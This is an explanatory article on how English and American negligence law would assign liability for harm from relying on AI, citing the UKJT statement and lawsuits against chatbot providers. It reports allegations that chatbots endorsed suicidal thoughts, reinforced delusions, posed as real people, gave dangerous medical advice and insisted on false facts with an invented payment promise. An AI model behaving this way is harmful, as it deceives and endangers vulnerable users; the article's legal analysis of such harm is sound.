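# How negligence law would assign liability for harm from relying on AI

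## What does a person harmed by relying on AI have to prove?

Negligence law lets a person recover money from someone whose carelessness harmed them. It is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs that courts compensate even when the two sides never made an agreement. Judges in England and the United States developed the rules of negligence case by case, mostly in disputes about accidents, defective goods and bad professional advice. They now have to apply the same rules to downstream reliance on AI, meaning acting on, building on or depending on an AI system that someone else supplies.

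Few courts have ruled on a claim for harm from relying on AI, and England and Wales has no liability statute written for AI. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that tort law will largely govern the most advanced systems in the United States until legislators regulate their development more heavily, and that negligence is the most general claim in tort law. Anyone assessing whether an AI company would be liable therefore starts from the ordinary elements of negligence and reasons by analogy.

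### The UKJT Legal Statement

The most thorough attempt at that reasoning for English law is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The UKJT is an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil courts of England and Wales. Six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with a wider expert group, according to *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, a notice from 5RB, the chambers of one of the six. The taskforce consulted the public on a draft in January and February 2026.

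The statement does not bind judges. But English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to find this one persuasive too. The statement is best read as a prediction by well-placed lawyers. Because the taskforce's remit includes promoting the use of English law, it is likely to be somewhat optimistic about how well that law will cope.

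The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the draft used "autonomous" to mean able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. Such a system responds unpredictably to inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over the result. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports that the drafters based the definition on autonomy because they thought it was the feature of AI most closely connected with legal uncertainty.

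### Who can be liable

A claimant has to name a human being or a company as the defendant, and there are usually several to choose from. In the UKJT's view, an AI has no legal personality in English law, so it cannot owe a duty or be liable for anything. Nor can anyone be liable on its behalf in the way that an employer is liable for the wrongs of an employee, although an employer may be liable when a human employee uses AI carelessly.

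The supply chain begins with data providers and the foundation model developer, which trains a general-purpose model that others build on. An application developer turns that model into a specific tool. A deployer is a business or professional that uses the tool with its customers, patients or the public. "Provider" covers any company in these roles that supplies an AI system to others. The taskforce's list also includes hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* traces that list to the Ada Lovelace Institute. One company may hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its own models and also offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

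The person harmed may never have used the AI system. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No court has yet tested these allegations and arguments at trial.

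### The five elements

Suppose an application developer builds software on another company's foundation model to mark suspected tumours on chest scans, and sells it to a hospital. A radiologist accepts the software's report that a scan is clear, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for a year. The patient sues the application developer. As the claimant (plaintiff in American courts), she has to prove each element of negligence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true.

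Summaries of negligence law differ on how many elements a claimant must prove. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's digest of the UKJT statement, lists four: duty, breach, causation and foreseeable loss. A five-element version splits causation into factual cause and proximate cause and treats damage as a separate element. Splitting causation is useful for AI because an AI system's opacity makes factual cause hard to prove, while its unpredictability complicates proximate cause.

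The patient must first show a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person or class of people. Her radiologist owes her this duty whether or not he uses software to read the scan. The developer is a stranger to her, and the tests for whether one stranger owes another a duty differ between England and the American states. In the UKJT's view, the maker of such a narrow tool may owe her a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm.

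She must then prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. The missed tumour does not prove this, because even software that outperforms most radiologists will miss some tumours. The developer is in breach only if it did something careless, such as releasing the software without testing it on images from the older scanners this hospital uses. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT similarly suggests that when a chatbot gives false information, the focus should be on the careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that permitted the output. So the patient needs test records and engineers' evidence more than she needs the faulty report. Even with that evidence, a judge may struggle to decide whether the developer was careless, because a system can develop its behaviour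 through processes that its own developers do not understand.

The patient must also prove factual cause, usually by showing that she would have avoided the harm but for the breach. Her claim fails if the cancer was already incurable on the day of the scan, or if proper testing would not have exposed the fault. The software's opacity hurts her most here. There may be no one who can explain why it cleared her scan, and without logs no one can reconstruct what a better-tested version would have done.

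The UKJT thinks English judges can handle problems in proving causation. They can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and they can hear expert evidence from simulations that run the system with different inputs or guardrails. If several parties' breaches combined to cause a single harm, proof that one of them materially contributed to it may be enough; Mishcon de Reya notes that the Supreme Court recently endorsed this as a general principle. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), an asbestos case in which the limits of scientific knowledge made but-for causation impossible to prove, the House of Lords instead accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk of injury. Courts have not applied that exception outside personal injury. This limit would not affect the patient, but it might well defeat a claim by a business that lost only money.

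Proximate cause, which English lawyers often call remoteness, limits how far responsibility extends along a chain of events. American courts commonly ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains that this test is awkward to apply to AI because a developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce in response to a new input. The test is easier to apply if the question is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer of tumour-detection software could not have foreseen a particular error on a particular scan, but it knows that the software will sometimes miss a tumour and that a patient may then go untreated. *Acting with AI* accepts that foreseeability in this general sense helps to establish a duty, and treats dividing fault between several parties as the harder problem. In the example, the developer would argue that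 the radiologist's failure to look at the scan himself was an intervening act that ended the developer's responsibility.

Last, the claimant must prove damage. If a second radiologist catches the tumour the next morning and treatment starts on time, the developer may have been just as careless, but the patient has no claim in negligence.

### Contract and strict product liability

The patient needs to sue the developer in tort because she has no contract with it, and a contract generally gives rights only to the people who made it. The hospital does have a contract with the developer, which may put it in a much better or much worse position than hers. If the developer warranted that the software would reach a certain accuracy and it falls short, the developer has broken the contract however careful it was. But the contract may also cap or exclude the developer's liability.

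The UKJT expects contract to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and its draft suggested that cases needing a negligence analysis might be rare. That seems more plausible for businesses than for patients or bystanders, who had no chance to negotiate. Contracts between businesses can still affect whom an injured person is able to recover from. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. The defendant who is easiest to sue may therefore also have the least money to pay compensation.

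Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability, but the UKJT thinks it generally applies only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as an autonomous vehicle. The scan software, sold on its own, would probably fall outside the Act. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, covers software and AI systems. Where there is no contract, no carelessness and no defective product, English law leaves the loss with the person who suffered it.

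### Three events

The most familiar way that relying on AI causes harm is through a wrong output. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In another suit, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

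An update can cause harm even where the system used to work well. Suppose the foundation model developer replaces its model with a newer version, and the scan software begins to miss small tumours that it used to flag. The hospital has changed nothing and may not know about the change. The patient may find it easier to prove factual cause in this case, because an expert can run the old version on the same scan, if someone has kept it, to see whether it would have flagged the tumour.

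Withdrawing an AI system can cause harm even if the system never gave a wrong answer. For example, a hospital that cut its radiology staff after adopting a system may be unable to read its scans in time once the developer switches it off. The complaint is then that the developer stopped helping, and the common law has always been slower to impose liability for that than for doing harm.

### Four kinds of loss

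The kind of loss a claimant suffered matters as much as how it happened. Courts most readily allow negligence claims for bodily injury, including death. They allow claims for property damage almost as readily, such as when a warehouse owner's stock spoils because an AI-run cooling system set the wrong temperature.

Psychiatric harm is harder to claim for than physical harm. English courts require a recognised psychiatric illness, not just distress, and many American states add limits of their own. Much of the current litigation involves psychiatric harm. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm to them or their relatives, in part by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts.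 Psychiatric and physical harm overlap in practice. Of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' coordination motion, five include wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to the claimant's body or damage to their property. The UKJT's draft gave the example of an AI that wrongly predicts a commodity price and leads a company to make a losing trade. The scan patient's lost wages are not pure economic loss, because they follow from her illness. The distinction can decide a case because English courts generally allow recovery for pure economic loss only where the defendant had assumed a responsibility to the claimant, and American courts restrict it under their own rules.

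### What a pleading-stage ruling decides

Most rulings on AI harm so far come from the first stage of an American lawsuit. The plaintiff files a complaint alleging what happened. The defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give no remedy even if all the allegations were true. To decide the motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and hears no witnesses.

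The best-known example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that a chatbot's conversations with her 14-year-old son contributed to his suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss parts of the case. She held that the mother had adequately pleaded that the defendants owed a duty of care, and that product liability law could apply to the app. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) cautions that such a ruling does not establish that the alleged facts are true or that the claim will succeed. The mother still had to prove breach, causation and damage. A dismissal can be more informative, because it means the plaintiff would lose even if her allegations were true, though judges often let plaintiffs amend the complaint and try again.

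Many cases end before the plaintiff has proved anything. In January 2026, the parties to *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado suit over another young person's death, told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. When a case settles, the court does not rule on liability.

English courts also decide points on assumed facts, and the word "arguable" in a judgment is a sign that they have done so. In *Begum v Maran* (2021) the Court of Appeal found it at least arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after selling a vessel for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The court left for trial whether the broker did owe that duty.

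## When does foreseeable harm create a duty of care, and how much care?

Foreseeability comes into a negligence claim more than once. A judge deciding whether a duty of care exists considers a whole class of cases, asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm to people in the claimant's position. Breach depends on what the particular defendant did, how likely and how serious the harm was, and what it would have taken to prevent it. Foreseeability also helps set the limits of proximate cause.

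In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road outside. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee that one might some day hurt a passer-by. The House of Lords accepted this but held that the club had not been careless, because the risk was too small for a reasonable club to act on. Likewise, an AI provider may owe its users a duty of care and know that its system will sometimes harm one of them, yet not be in breach.

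### Palsgraf and Donoghue

The best-known American case on duty began at a Brooklyn railway station in 1924. Guards helping a man aboard a moving train knocked a package wrapped in newspaper out of his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and the shock toppled scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court overturned the award by four votes to three.

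Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards owed Palsgraf no duty because they could not tell from the package that dropping it might hurt someone standing so far away. They may have been careless towards the man carrying it, but she could not base her claim on a wrong to somebody else. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that a careless defendant may be liable even to people who nobody would have thought were at risk. He agreed that liability needed a limit, but he placed it in proximate cause, which he called a matter of practical politics, and he would have upheld the jury's verdict.

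The disagreement matters most for people harmed by an AI system they never used. If a chatbot user attacks someone and the victim sues the provider, the provider can argue under Cardozo's approach that it owed the victim no duty of care. Under Andrews's approach, it would have to contest causation instead, usually before a jury.

English and Scottish courts treat *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish appeal that the House of Lords decided in 1932, as the foundation of the modern law of negligence. May Donoghue alleged that she had found a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. She had no contract to sue on because a friend had bought the drink. The Lords held, by three to two, that the manufacturer would owe her a duty of care if her allegations, which were never tested at trial, were true. Lord Atkin reasoned from a general principle that people must take care not to injure their neighbours,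 meaning anyone so closely and directly affected by what they do that they ought to have that person in mind.

Lord Atkin limited the manufacturer's duty to goods that would reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way, as with an opaque sealed bottle. An AI-generated report that a radiologist is supposed to check fits that condition less well. That may be why the UKJT, in considering the developer of scan-reading software, gives weight to whether radiologists would find the software's errors hard to detect. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that the taskforce also cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, to illustrate how a doctor and a supplier may split liability.

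### Caparo and Robinson

In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor that had relied on a company's audited accounts sued the auditors. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed it no duty, and listed three requirements for a duty of care. The harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough (proximity), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. For years, lower courts often treated the list as a test for every negligence claim, which let defendants argue about fairness even when they had plainly injured someone.

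The Supreme Court corrected this in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer in the street had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76. Lord Reed explained that when a case falls within an established category of duty, judges should apply that duty without reconsidering whether it is fair. They should weigh fairness only in novel situations, developing the law in small steps by analogy with earlier decisions. The officers' own actions had endangered Robinson, so they owed her an ordinary duty of care, which the court found they had breached.

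After *Robinson*, much will depend on whether judges see harm from AI as a new situation. Someone physically injured by faulty software will argue that the provider is effectively a manufacturer, so *Donoghue* already establishes a duty of care. The provider will answer that it supplied information, which someone else chose to act on. The claimant's argument looks stronger where the software acts directly on the physical world, and weaker where a professional was meant to exercise judgement in between. The UKJT expects judges to proceed by analogy here too, but no English judge has yet had to choose between these arguments at a trial about AI.

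### Three American approaches

California starts from a statute, section 1714 of its Civil Code, under which everyone must answer for injuries that their lack of ordinary care causes. Judges then decide whether a class of cases deserves an exception. They take their list of considerations from *Rowland v Christian* (1968), in which a broken tap handle cut a guest's hand after his host, who knew about the crack, had failed to warn him:

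- how foreseeable harm to the plaintiff was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury
- how much moral blame attaches to that conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of imposing a duty
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance.

California judges apply the list to broad categories of conduct. In *Cabral v Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a motorway for a snack, and another driver veered off the road and died when he hit the lorry. The California Supreme Court found it enough that stopping beside a motorway can, in general, lead to collisions, whether or not that particular crash was foreseeable.

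The court confirmed in *Brown v USA Taekwondo* (2021) that judges may use the *Rowland* factors to remove a duty but not to create one. If the defendant merely failed to protect the plaintiff from a danger it did not create, the plaintiff must first establish a duty on another ground, such as a special relationship.

This could affect *Raine v OpenAI*, a suit in the California Superior Court that was still pending in July 2026. According to Mandagere's summary, the family alleges that ChatGPT's messages encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents, and that OpenAI owed vulnerable users a duty to put security measures in place. If the family can show that the messages made his situation worse, they do not need to prove a special relationship. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times, which bears more on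 whether it took enough care than on whether it owed a duty of care.

Florida's test is more generous to plaintiffs. In *McCain v Florida Power Corp* (1992), a worker's trenching machine hit a live underground cable after the power company marked where it was safe to dig. The Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant owes a duty when its conduct foreseeably creates a "zone of risk" that poses a general threat of harm to others. It treated duty as a low threshold for getting into court and left the details of how the injury happened to the proximate cause analysis.

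The American Law Institute went furthest in separating foreseeability from duty. Under section 7 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may deny or limit the duty for a class of cases on grounds of principle or policy, but should not consider foreseeability in that decision. The Restatement treats foreseeability as a question of fact that belongs in breach and scope of liability. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this position in *Thompson v Kaczinski* (2009), after a storm blew parts of a dismantled trampoline from a garden into a driver's path. Courts in most states still consider foreseeability when they decide duty.

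### Why it matters who decides

The judge decides whether a duty exists, and in the United States a jury usually decides whether it was breached. If foreseeability is part of duty, a judge who thinks the harm was unforeseeable can dismiss the case, sometimes before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendant's internal documents. If it is part of breach only, the judge should leave it to the jury unless reasonable jurors could reach only one answer.

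In a claim about AI, when foreseeability is decided may matter more than whether a judge or a jury decides it. The best evidence of what a provider could have foreseen is probably in its own test results, incident reports and staff messages. A plaintiff gets access to these in discovery, which comes after the court denies a motion to dismiss. Discovery is also expensive, so the prospect of it gives defendants a reason to settle. Later judges may also follow a ruling on duty in similar cases, while a jury's finding of breach decides only the case before it.

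The choice matters less in England, where judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury. But a judge can still strike out a claim at an early stage on the ground that no duty could exist, and a higher court's ruling on duty binds the courts below it.

### The duty ruling in Garcia

The ruling that tested these ideas most directly on an AI company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), issued that May by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the Character A.I. app in April 2023, when he was 14. The app let users talk to chatbots with fictional personalities, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and up. According to the complaint, the company had designed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering, and many produced messages saying they were real people. Sewell became dependent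 on the app and withdrew from his family and from sport. He exchanged romantic messages with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His therapist had not known about the app.

The complaint also made allegations about what the defendants knew. The two founders of Character Technologies had worked on a chatbot model at Google. Google refused to release that model to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's words. The founders left and launched their own app about a year later.

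The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Florida law recognises such a duty when a defendant takes custody and control of a person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son, but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Conway did not accept this argument, for which Garcia cited no authority.

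Her alternative argument succeeded. Judge Conway applied *McCain*, under which a duty arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and a later requirement that the defendant be in a position to control the risk. She found the complaint full of allegations that the defendants knew about the dangers. She held that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public, were in a position to control that risk, and therefore owed a duty to reduce it or to see that others had enough protection from it. In the same order, she allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned the app's design.

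Judge Conway's reasoning on duty takes up about two pages and does not address whether the foreseeable risk had to be suicide, psychological dependence or just some kind of harm. She also referred to "Defendants" together, although Character Technologies had launched the app and Google's part was in dispute. Eric Goldman, a law professor who strongly criticised the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the defendants to raise duty again at summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence. He pointed out that at the pleading stage the judge could not consider corrective measures that Google or Character Technologies might have taken after the 2021 warnings.

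Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The order is therefore a trial judge's reading of Florida law on assumed facts, and no appeal court has reviewed it. It is still useful to plaintiffs in Florida, because *McCain* requires only a foreseeable general risk of harm. Law360 reports that OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have known what the gunman planned. *McCain* would not require that knowledge, but OpenAI could still argue that releasing ChatGPT did not foreseeably create a general risk of violence, or that it could not control that risk.

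### Can anyone foresee the uses of a general-purpose model?

The maker of tumour-detection software knows what its customers will use it for, but a foundation model developer may have customers in medicine, accounting, game design and many fields it has never thought about. The UKJT relies on this difference. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT considers that a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and that claimants may struggle to prove a particular use was foreseeable when the range of possible uses is so wide. A&O Shearman concludes that negligence liability is more likely to fall on application developers and deployers. It also notes that English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indeterminate class of people.

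Several scholars go further and doubt whether developers can foresee what AI systems will do even in an expected use. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a system's autonomy shields the people behind it from liability by hiding the foreseeability and intent that existing doctrines depend on. They cite Ryan Calo, who wrote that the emergent behaviour of robots strains rules built on foreseeability, and Yavar Bathaee, who made a similar point about opaque models. To keep developers from escaping liability, Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use evidence of how a system operates, including its safety architecture, to work out what the people responsible should have foreseen and done.

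Other scholars reply that this asks for too much detail and that foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough. *Acting with AI* attributes this argument to Anat Lior. *Cabral* gives it some support from case law. If a Californian judge need only ask whether stopping beside a motorway tends to cause collisions, it should be enough that chatbots giving medical advice will sometimes get it dangerously wrong. A chatbot's wide range of uses does not make each one hard to foresee, since a company that offers a chatbot to the public knows that people will ask it about their health.

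The evidence for this general kind of foresight is likely to come from the provider itself. If its testers had recorded the model endorsing delusions, or users had already reported similar incidents, it would struggle to claim surprise. In *Garcia*, much of this evidence came from alleged warnings by Google's employees. The lawsuits themselves are now evidence too, since after *Garcia* and *Raine* a company releasing a companion chatbot would find it hard to say that it had never considered the risk of suicide.

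However, a rule that depends on what the provider knew could reward ignorance. Rane (2026) argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Foreseeability therefore depends largely on whether the system's creators investigate, and at present they have little incentive to. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for governing foundation models, similarly worries that the threat of liability will discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. The law partly addresses this problem by treating harm as foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have discovered the risk, even if this one did not, so skipping an obvious test is no defence. But a court may struggle to determine what an unperformed test would have shown, which is one reason Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before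 release.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Bristows understood the UKJT's draft to be about a model that someone uses for an unforeseeable purpose after a company further down the supply chain has failed to test it. On that reading, the draft would protect the developer of a model that a small firm had connected to a chemical plant without telling anyone. It would not obviously protect OpenAI when a member of the public asks ChatGPT about chest pain, because OpenAI is also the application developer in that case. Mandagere reports that the taskforce thinks foundation model developers may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what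 it does in autonomous mode.

Claimants have a harder case when the harm comes from a user's deliberate misuse. The UKJT thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could owe a duty for creating a source of danger if it released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the system could do, but it expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system with a knife manufacturer, who also knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could cause much more widespread harm.

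Based on these arguments, a court would probably find a duty of care where a provider offers a system directly to the public and a common use of it leads to bodily injury. That prediction is much less certain for a developer whose model is built into someone else's product.

### How much care is reasonable?

The usual American starting point is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

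B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot handles 24 million health conversations a year. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer that causes serious harm, which costs the victim $500,000 on average. The provider could prevent all of these cases with a safeguard that costs $3 million a year.

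24,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 24 cases a year

24 × 500,000 dollars = 12 million dollars a year

The expected harm is four times the cost of the safeguard, so leaving it out is a breach. The scale of the service matters because the risk to a single user seems like one a reasonable person would ignore, as in *Bolton*, but the provider faces the risk across all 24 million conversations. If those conversations are independent, the chance of a year without a serious case is about one in 26 billion.

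Safeguards do not prevent every case, so the cost of a safeguard should be weighed against only the harm it would actually avoid. With these figures, it has to prevent at least six of the 24 cases to justify its cost. If it prevents only a tenth of them, it avoids $1.2 million of harm, which is less than the safeguard costs, and the provider may reasonably do without it.

The burden also includes the benefits that other users lose because of the safeguard. Suppose it makes the chatbot refuse one harmless health question in a hundred, or 240,000 a year, and each refusal costs the user 10 dollars in time and trouble. The burden rises from 3 million to 5.4 million dollars. If the safeguard stops half the serious cases, it avoids 6 million dollars of harm, which is now only slightly more than the burden. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence has an advantage here because it takes benefits to third parties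 into account, while stricter forms of liability might push developers into withholding useful functions. Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 also lets English judges consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity.

The answer depends heavily on the value of L. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented by a safety measure at more than $13 million. If the cases in the example were deaths and a court used that figure, preventing just one a year would justify the cost of the safeguard.

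Few litigants will have numbers this neat. American juries are usually instructed on what a reasonable person would do, without the formula, and English judges weigh the same considerations informally. The formula is most useful for showing which facts to look for. Foreseeability enters through P, the probability that a reasonable provider would have estimated at the time. According to Mandagere, the UKJT accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. Where a system has taught itself, the taskforce expects judges to focus on the data its developers supplied and how they tested its outputs.

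A defendant who knows that a particular person is vulnerable has to take more care to protect them. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic who had sight in only one eye, even if it need not have given them to his colleagues, because an injury to his good eye would blind him. By analogy, a chatbot provider that has reason to think a user is a child or is suicidal may have to take precautions that would be excessive for other users.

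Proving breach will often need expensive experts and a long search through the provider's documents. Ramakrishnan proposes letting plaintiffs take a case to the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example when a chatbot's messages encourage a child's suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. American courts already allow something similar for accidents that do not normally happen without negligence, but applying the idea to AI would be new.

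### Industry custom

Courts usually accept what other companies do as evidence of what is reasonable. Common use of a precaution shows that it is practical and that people who know the business think it worth having. The UKJT considers industry guidance, such as the material collected by the AI Standards Hub, a useful yardstick for AI.

Following industry custom does not conclusively show reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Working radios would have picked up the storm warnings, but few tug companies supplied them. Judge Hand still held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that did only what its competitors do could be found negligent if an inexpensive and effective safeguard was available. This matters especially in AI because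 a handful of companies train the leading models and set the industry's custom.

Professionals get more protection. An English doctor or lawyer is generally not negligent if a responsible body of the profession would have acted the same way and its view withstands logical analysis. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have each suggested a professional standard for AI developers. This might raise standards in the long run, but if courts gave developers the deference that doctors receive, custom would protect them more than it protects other manufacturers. A settled body of professional opinion is also hard to identify in a field where practice changes every few months.

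Changes in professional practice can create liability as well as limit it. The UKJT suggests that a professional may be negligent for failing to use AI, such as a radiologist who does not use a system that could have detected a cancer. A&O Shearman expects this to matter mainly where the choice of tool could greatly affect the outcome.

### The Hangzhou hallucination case

A Chinese court has gone further than any of the rulings above by deciding, on the evidence, whether an AI provider had taken enough care. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报, reports that in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it generated false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and produced a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 dollars) if its information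 was wrong. After he showed it admissions information from the university's website, it generated an admission of error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that an AI is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, and that the company had not used the model to communicate any such commitment of its own. It also held that ordinary social understanding and business practice gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise. This finding concerned the offer of money, and the court did not rule out reasonable reliance on a chatbot's factual answers.

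The court then decided that the chatbot was a service and not a product, so that Liang had to prove fault. One of its reasons was that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their systems generate. American defendants use much the same argument to deny that they owe a duty. The Hangzhou court used it only to reject strict liability, and went on to set out a standard of care in three parts, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), explains in English:

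- **Prohibited content.** Providers must strictly review toxic, harmful and illegal material. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for 浙江法治报, reads this as a duty to achieve a result: if the system generates illegal content, the provider is at fault.
- **Warnings.** Providers must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. Where a question involves personal or property safety, they must give a clear warning at the right moment.
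- **Accuracy.** Providers do not have to guarantee correct answers, but they must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry and reach the average level of reliability in the market.

The company met this standard by putting notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking facts and pursuing the claim. The court classed these as purely economic interests, and he produced no evidence of an actual loss. The court also found that the false information had not affected his decision about where to apply. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that neither side appealed.

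An English or American judge could accept much of this, but might be less willing to treat the industry average as sufficient care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. The Hangzhou decision is also a first-instance ruling that does not bind other Chinese courts, and the full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026.

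The court indicated that providers must meet higher technical requirements and take special measures to protect users when their services involve life safety or mental health, such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. Liang's question was about university admissions, so the court did not have to say what those measures are. King & Wood Mallesons treats it as an open question what extra safeguards a provider would need if a hallucination led to the mental harm or death of a child or another vulnerable user.

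## When does a person's own decision break the chain of causation?

A chatbot's answer does no physical harm until somebody acts on it, for example when a user stops taking a medicine or a radiologist sends a patient home. The claimant has to show that this person would have decided differently if the provider had taken reasonable care. She also has to persuade the court that the person's decision does not end the provider's responsibility.

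### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman who had drunk tea laced with arsenic went to a casualty department, where the doctor on duty refused to see him. The doctor was careless, but the watchman's widow lost her claim because he could not have been treated in time to save his life.

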